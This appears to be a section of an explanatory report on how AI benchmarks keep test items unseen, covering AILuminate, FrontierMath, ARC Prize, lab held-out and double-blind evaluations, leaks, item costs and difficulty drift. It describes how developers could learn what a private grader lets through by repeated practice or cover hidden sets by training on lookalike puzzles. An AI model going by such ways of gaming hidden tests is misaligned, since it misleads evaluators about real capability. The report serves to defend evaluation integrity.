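The online practice test uses the same private grading program as the official test. A developer who practises against it many times could learn what that program lets through, and that knowledge would carry over to the hidden prompts. Ghosh and colleagues list a strict limit on the number of evaluations per developer among the safeguards they did not adopt.

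Ghosh and colleagues took the public sample of 1,200 prompts from the practice set, but *Technical Users* describes it as a tenth of the official test. If that is literally true, a tenth of the hidden prompts are public.

#### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it has contained 338 problems since June 2026, of which 12 are public, and OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owns the original 300 problems and can see all their solutions except those for a planned 50-problem holdout, for which it receives only the questions.

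*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong discussion, includes a statement that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Keeping that promise would prevent the worst kind of contamination, but OpenAI could still run each new model version on the problems and use the results to choose its next step, so the items would not be unseen. Even for the holdout, mathematicians or a strong model could work out answers from the questions.

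The holdout is also small. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a comparison on 50 problems has 80% power only for gains of about 20 points or more.

#### ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles. Its 2025 competition is a clear example of the unseen-only rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), entrants could use intermediate scores on 120 "semi-private" tasks to guide their changes, but a different 120 private tasks determined the final ranking.

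Commercial models get their final score from the semi-private tasks. ARC Prize sends these tasks to each company's servers under agreements that the company will retain no data, and tells companies not to expect repeated rounds of testing and improvement. The newest version is made up of small games called environments, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that results for individual environments are available only for the 25 public ones. For the hidden sets, developers get one overall score, which reveals much less about the tasks than a breakdown would.

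Without fresh items, an evaluation can miss that a gain doesn't carry over to other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used three public environments to build supporting software for a model, then tried it on others. The software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment, but the score stayed at 0% on another environment.

#### Laboratories

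Google's original Gemini report, reposted in HackerNoon's *gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models responsible deployment*, distinguished two kinds of test. The model team used development evaluations to guide improvements throughout training. A separate group ran assurance evaluations on strictly held-out datasets, and only high-level insights went back into training. The July 2026 card for Gemini 3.6 Flash describes part of the same arrangement. Specialists outside the development team try to provoke harmful behaviour and pass high-level findings to the model team. Separate testers can still reuse old prompts, and the card doesn't report how many prompts they used or whether earlier versions had been tested on them.

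Google DeepMind has also tried a much stricter method. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe running a model inside a sealed computing environment that hides the evaluator's prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluator. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from AILuminate's reserve that no model had ever processed. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, encrypted the prompts and judged the answers. If none of those prompts was a variant of a practice prompt, the test fully met the unseen-only rule without relying on a company's promise to delete its logs.

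### Leaks, costs and uneven difficulty

Hidden items may leak gradually. ARC Prize acknowledges this risk for its semi-private tasks and replaces the benchmark with a new version roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a shrinking gap may mean that the hidden tasks have become familiar. This check is weak for small sets. In ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize accepts an outside submission if the two scores agree within 3 points, but at 50% accuracy a score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Unless matching the two sets removes much of that variation, many honest submissions would fail the 3-point test and some contaminated ones would pass.

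A sealed environment is the best protection against copying, but a held-out set that is reused still needs an access log and a threshold that rises with each result reported from it.

Developers can also prepare for hidden items without seeing any. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that a company can generate millions of puzzles resembling the public ones and, by training on them, cover much of a hidden set drawn from the same source. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 model that used the ARC-AGI colour code in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. The Foundation responded by making the private environments of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

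That remedy conflicts with random assignment, and which is better depends on the claim. ARC Prize wants to know how a model handles unfamiliar tasks, so preparation spoils the measurement. A developer choosing a model for customer support wants to know how well it handles customers' questions. If training on thousands of similar questions helps it do that, the improvement is real, and a random split will measure it correctly.

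The cost of writing new items is a more serious obstacle. Epoch AI calls its problems labour-intensive to create, and it charges for access to the answer-checking programs in its *FrontierMath* project on unsolved problems to help pay for more. When items are this expensive, three fresh reserves are usually unrealistic, and one reserve held by a custodian who answers pass or fail is the better option. In the 1,200-item example, this takes about 1,400 fewer items than fresh reserves of equal power. If each item takes an expert an hour, that saves about 1,400 hours of expert work, which would pay for a good deal of custody. Several developers can also share one custodian and one reserve, as they do with AILuminate.

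Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch, because few people can check the items. Epoch AI's June 2026 update corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. When errors are found after a verdict, the fairest remedy is to have a reviewer who doesn't know which model benefits correct the items, and then have the custodian rescore both models.

The remaining objection is that new items may be harder or easier than old ones. Even the designers can find the difference hard to predict. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* described the private environments as significantly more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public set as harder than the semi-private one. Both sets had passed the same check, in which ten people tried each environment and at least two had to solve it completely.

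Random assignment solves most of this problem for items that already exist. Two random sets will still differ somewhat by luck, but the standard error allows for that. When the developer has to write items later, the best protection is to keep the comparison paired, so that harder items lower both models' scores. Google DeepMind does something similar. It warns that scores from different model cards can't be compared because its safety prompts change, so it reports the change from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash instead.

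Most AILuminate grades compare a system's violation rate with that of a reference system, so a harder batch of prompts should affect both. The Excellent grade depends on a fixed rate of 0.1%, which doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the prompts. A system could therefore gain or lose that grade when MLCommons rotates in new prompts, even if the system hasn't changed.
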